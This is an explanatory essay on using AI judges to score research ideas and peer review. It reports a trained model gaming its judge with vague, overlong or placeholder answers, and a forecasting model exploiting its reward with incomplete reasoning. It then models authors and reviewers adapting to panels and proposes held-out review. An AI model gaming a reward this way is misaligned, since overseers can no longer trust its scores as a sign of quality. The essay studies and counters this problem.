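Training works like revision on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After thousands of rounds, the model may have found mistakes in the judge's scoring that no human author would look for.

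*Debate as Reward*, from April 2026, describes such a system for research ideas. A 14-billion-parameter model received a question from a published paper and proposed a method. Two analysts and an evaluator, all running on GPT-OSS-120B, then compared the proposal with the paper's abstract. The model's reward was 1 if its core method matched the paper's and 0 otherwise.

With earlier versions of the judge, the model learned to write very long ideas, or vague ones that could match almost anything. It also learned to write a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge then filled in an idea of its own, matched it to the abstract and gave full marks.

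The developers tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and tested changes on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled. With a single call to the model, 85% of the ideas that the judge rewarded were real matches. With the final panel, all of them were, but the panel recognised only 30% of the real matches. Like a winning question's rating, the 100% figure is probably a little too high, because the developers compared many versions on the same examples. A fixed set of examples also can't include tricks that a model learns later.

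The trained model did produce better ideas by some measures. This table gives average scores from 1 to 5. The model judge was Qwen 2.5 72B, and the experts rated ideas for a different set of 30 questions:

| | Model judge, before / after training | Experts, before / after training |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.77 / 4.28 | 2.83 / 3.43 |
| Effectiveness | 4.16 / 4.55 | 2.93 / 3.38 |
| Feasibility | 4.02 / 3.92 | 3.29 / 3.13 |

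The experts saw at least as much improvement in novelty and effectiveness as the model judge did, so there is no sign that the judge's scores rose faster than quality. But neither the experts nor the judge supplied the training reward, so the table can't show whether the reward rose faster than quality. Part of the gain also came from selection, since the trained model generated ten ideas per question and submitted the one it picked as most novel.

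The slight fall in feasibility fits the way the reward worked. The judges were told to ignore datasets, measures and experimental set-ups, so the model had no incentive to propose a sound test of its idea. The reward also required a published answer for comparison. A panel rating a new question has none, so a persuasive but empty proposal can more easily earn a high rating.

Mule and colleagues also had trouble when they used rewards alone to train a model to explain its forecasts. The model exploited the reward and produced incomplete reasoning. They fixed this by first training it on examples of complete explanations.

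### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

If a funder or conference relies on such panels, many authors will adapt to them at the same time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, from November 2026, models this adaptation as a game in which authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to win acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgements based on outward signs of quality. Both groups gradually move towards whichever choice rewards them more.

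The main example uses these invented values:

| | Work designed for acceptance | Exploratory research |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the author | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of acceptance, careful review | 45% | 65% |
| Chance of acceptance, quick review | 65% | 45% |
| Scientific value if accepted | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Acceptance is worth 1 to the author. If a share *y* of reviews are quick, work designed for acceptance therefore has an advantage of

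$$-0.1 + 0.4y$$

and it pays better once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Such work is cheaper to produce, so it also adds to the reviewers' load. In the example, quick reviewing pays better once more than half of the authors have switched.

The community then settles into one of two states. In one, everyone does exploratory work and reviews carefully, and each submission is worth 0.65 × 1.0 = 0.65 on average. In the other, everyone does the opposite, and the average is 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. The acceptance rate is 65% in both cases, so the 40% loss would not show up in publication counts.

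Small reforms may fail once the second state is established, because an author who switches alone still gets quick reviewers and a reviewer who switches alone still faces a heavy load. In the example, the better state returns if a permanent programme sends more than 75% of submissions to careful, independently funded review, or if careful reviewers receive a large enough reward. The reward can be temporary if it lasts until authors and reviewers benefit from the new habits without it.

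The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If work designed for acceptance had a value of 1.2, the second state would be better. The model still helps identify which quantities a funder should watch. A funder that uses a panel could track the cost of producing a proposal that passes, and have experts check the value of a random sample of funded studies.

### Keeping one reviewer out of the revisions

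The usual remedy in machine learning is to keep the final test separate from the feedback. In *TasteVal*, every submission received two scores. The model choosing the experiments saw only the first, because the program removed the second from every report. The final result used the second score. When one agent did both the planning and the programming, it was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the score it could see.

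A researcher can do the same with a held-out reviewer:

1. Choose a reviewer who takes no part in the revisions, and keep all of that reviewer's comments from the author.
2. Revise the design with the panel for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Give the held-out reviewer the first and last versions in random order, without saying which is which.
4. Compare the two gains, and use the held-out score for the decision.

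If the panel's score rises from 5.75 to 7.50 while the held-out reviewer's rises from 5.5 to 6.1, the design has improved, but the held-out reviewer's gain is only about a third of the panel's. On one design, this gap could be noise or a difference in how the two use the scale, so the comparison should cover about twenty designs. It would also help to have authors revise another twenty for the same length of time without the panel. If those designs' held-out scores rise just as much, the panel's comments added nothing.

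The held-out reviewer stays independent only until the author acts on its scores. If a design fails and the author tries again, the next version needs a new reviewer. A model from another company is a cheap option, but it may share the panel's preferences. For example, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a shared preference for confident wording, which could lead both the panel and the new reviewer to approve an edit that only makes the design sound bolder.

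A human expert is safer and need not read every candidate. Suppose the panel's ratings correlate at 0.4 with merit and it selects five of the twenty questions. Those five have an average merit of 0.49 standard deviations above the mean. If an expert then rates only these five, and the expert's ratings correlate at 0.5 with merit within that group, the expert's top-rated question has an expected merit of about 1.0, compared with 0.75 for the panel's. At 20 minutes each, rating the five takes the expert less than two hours.
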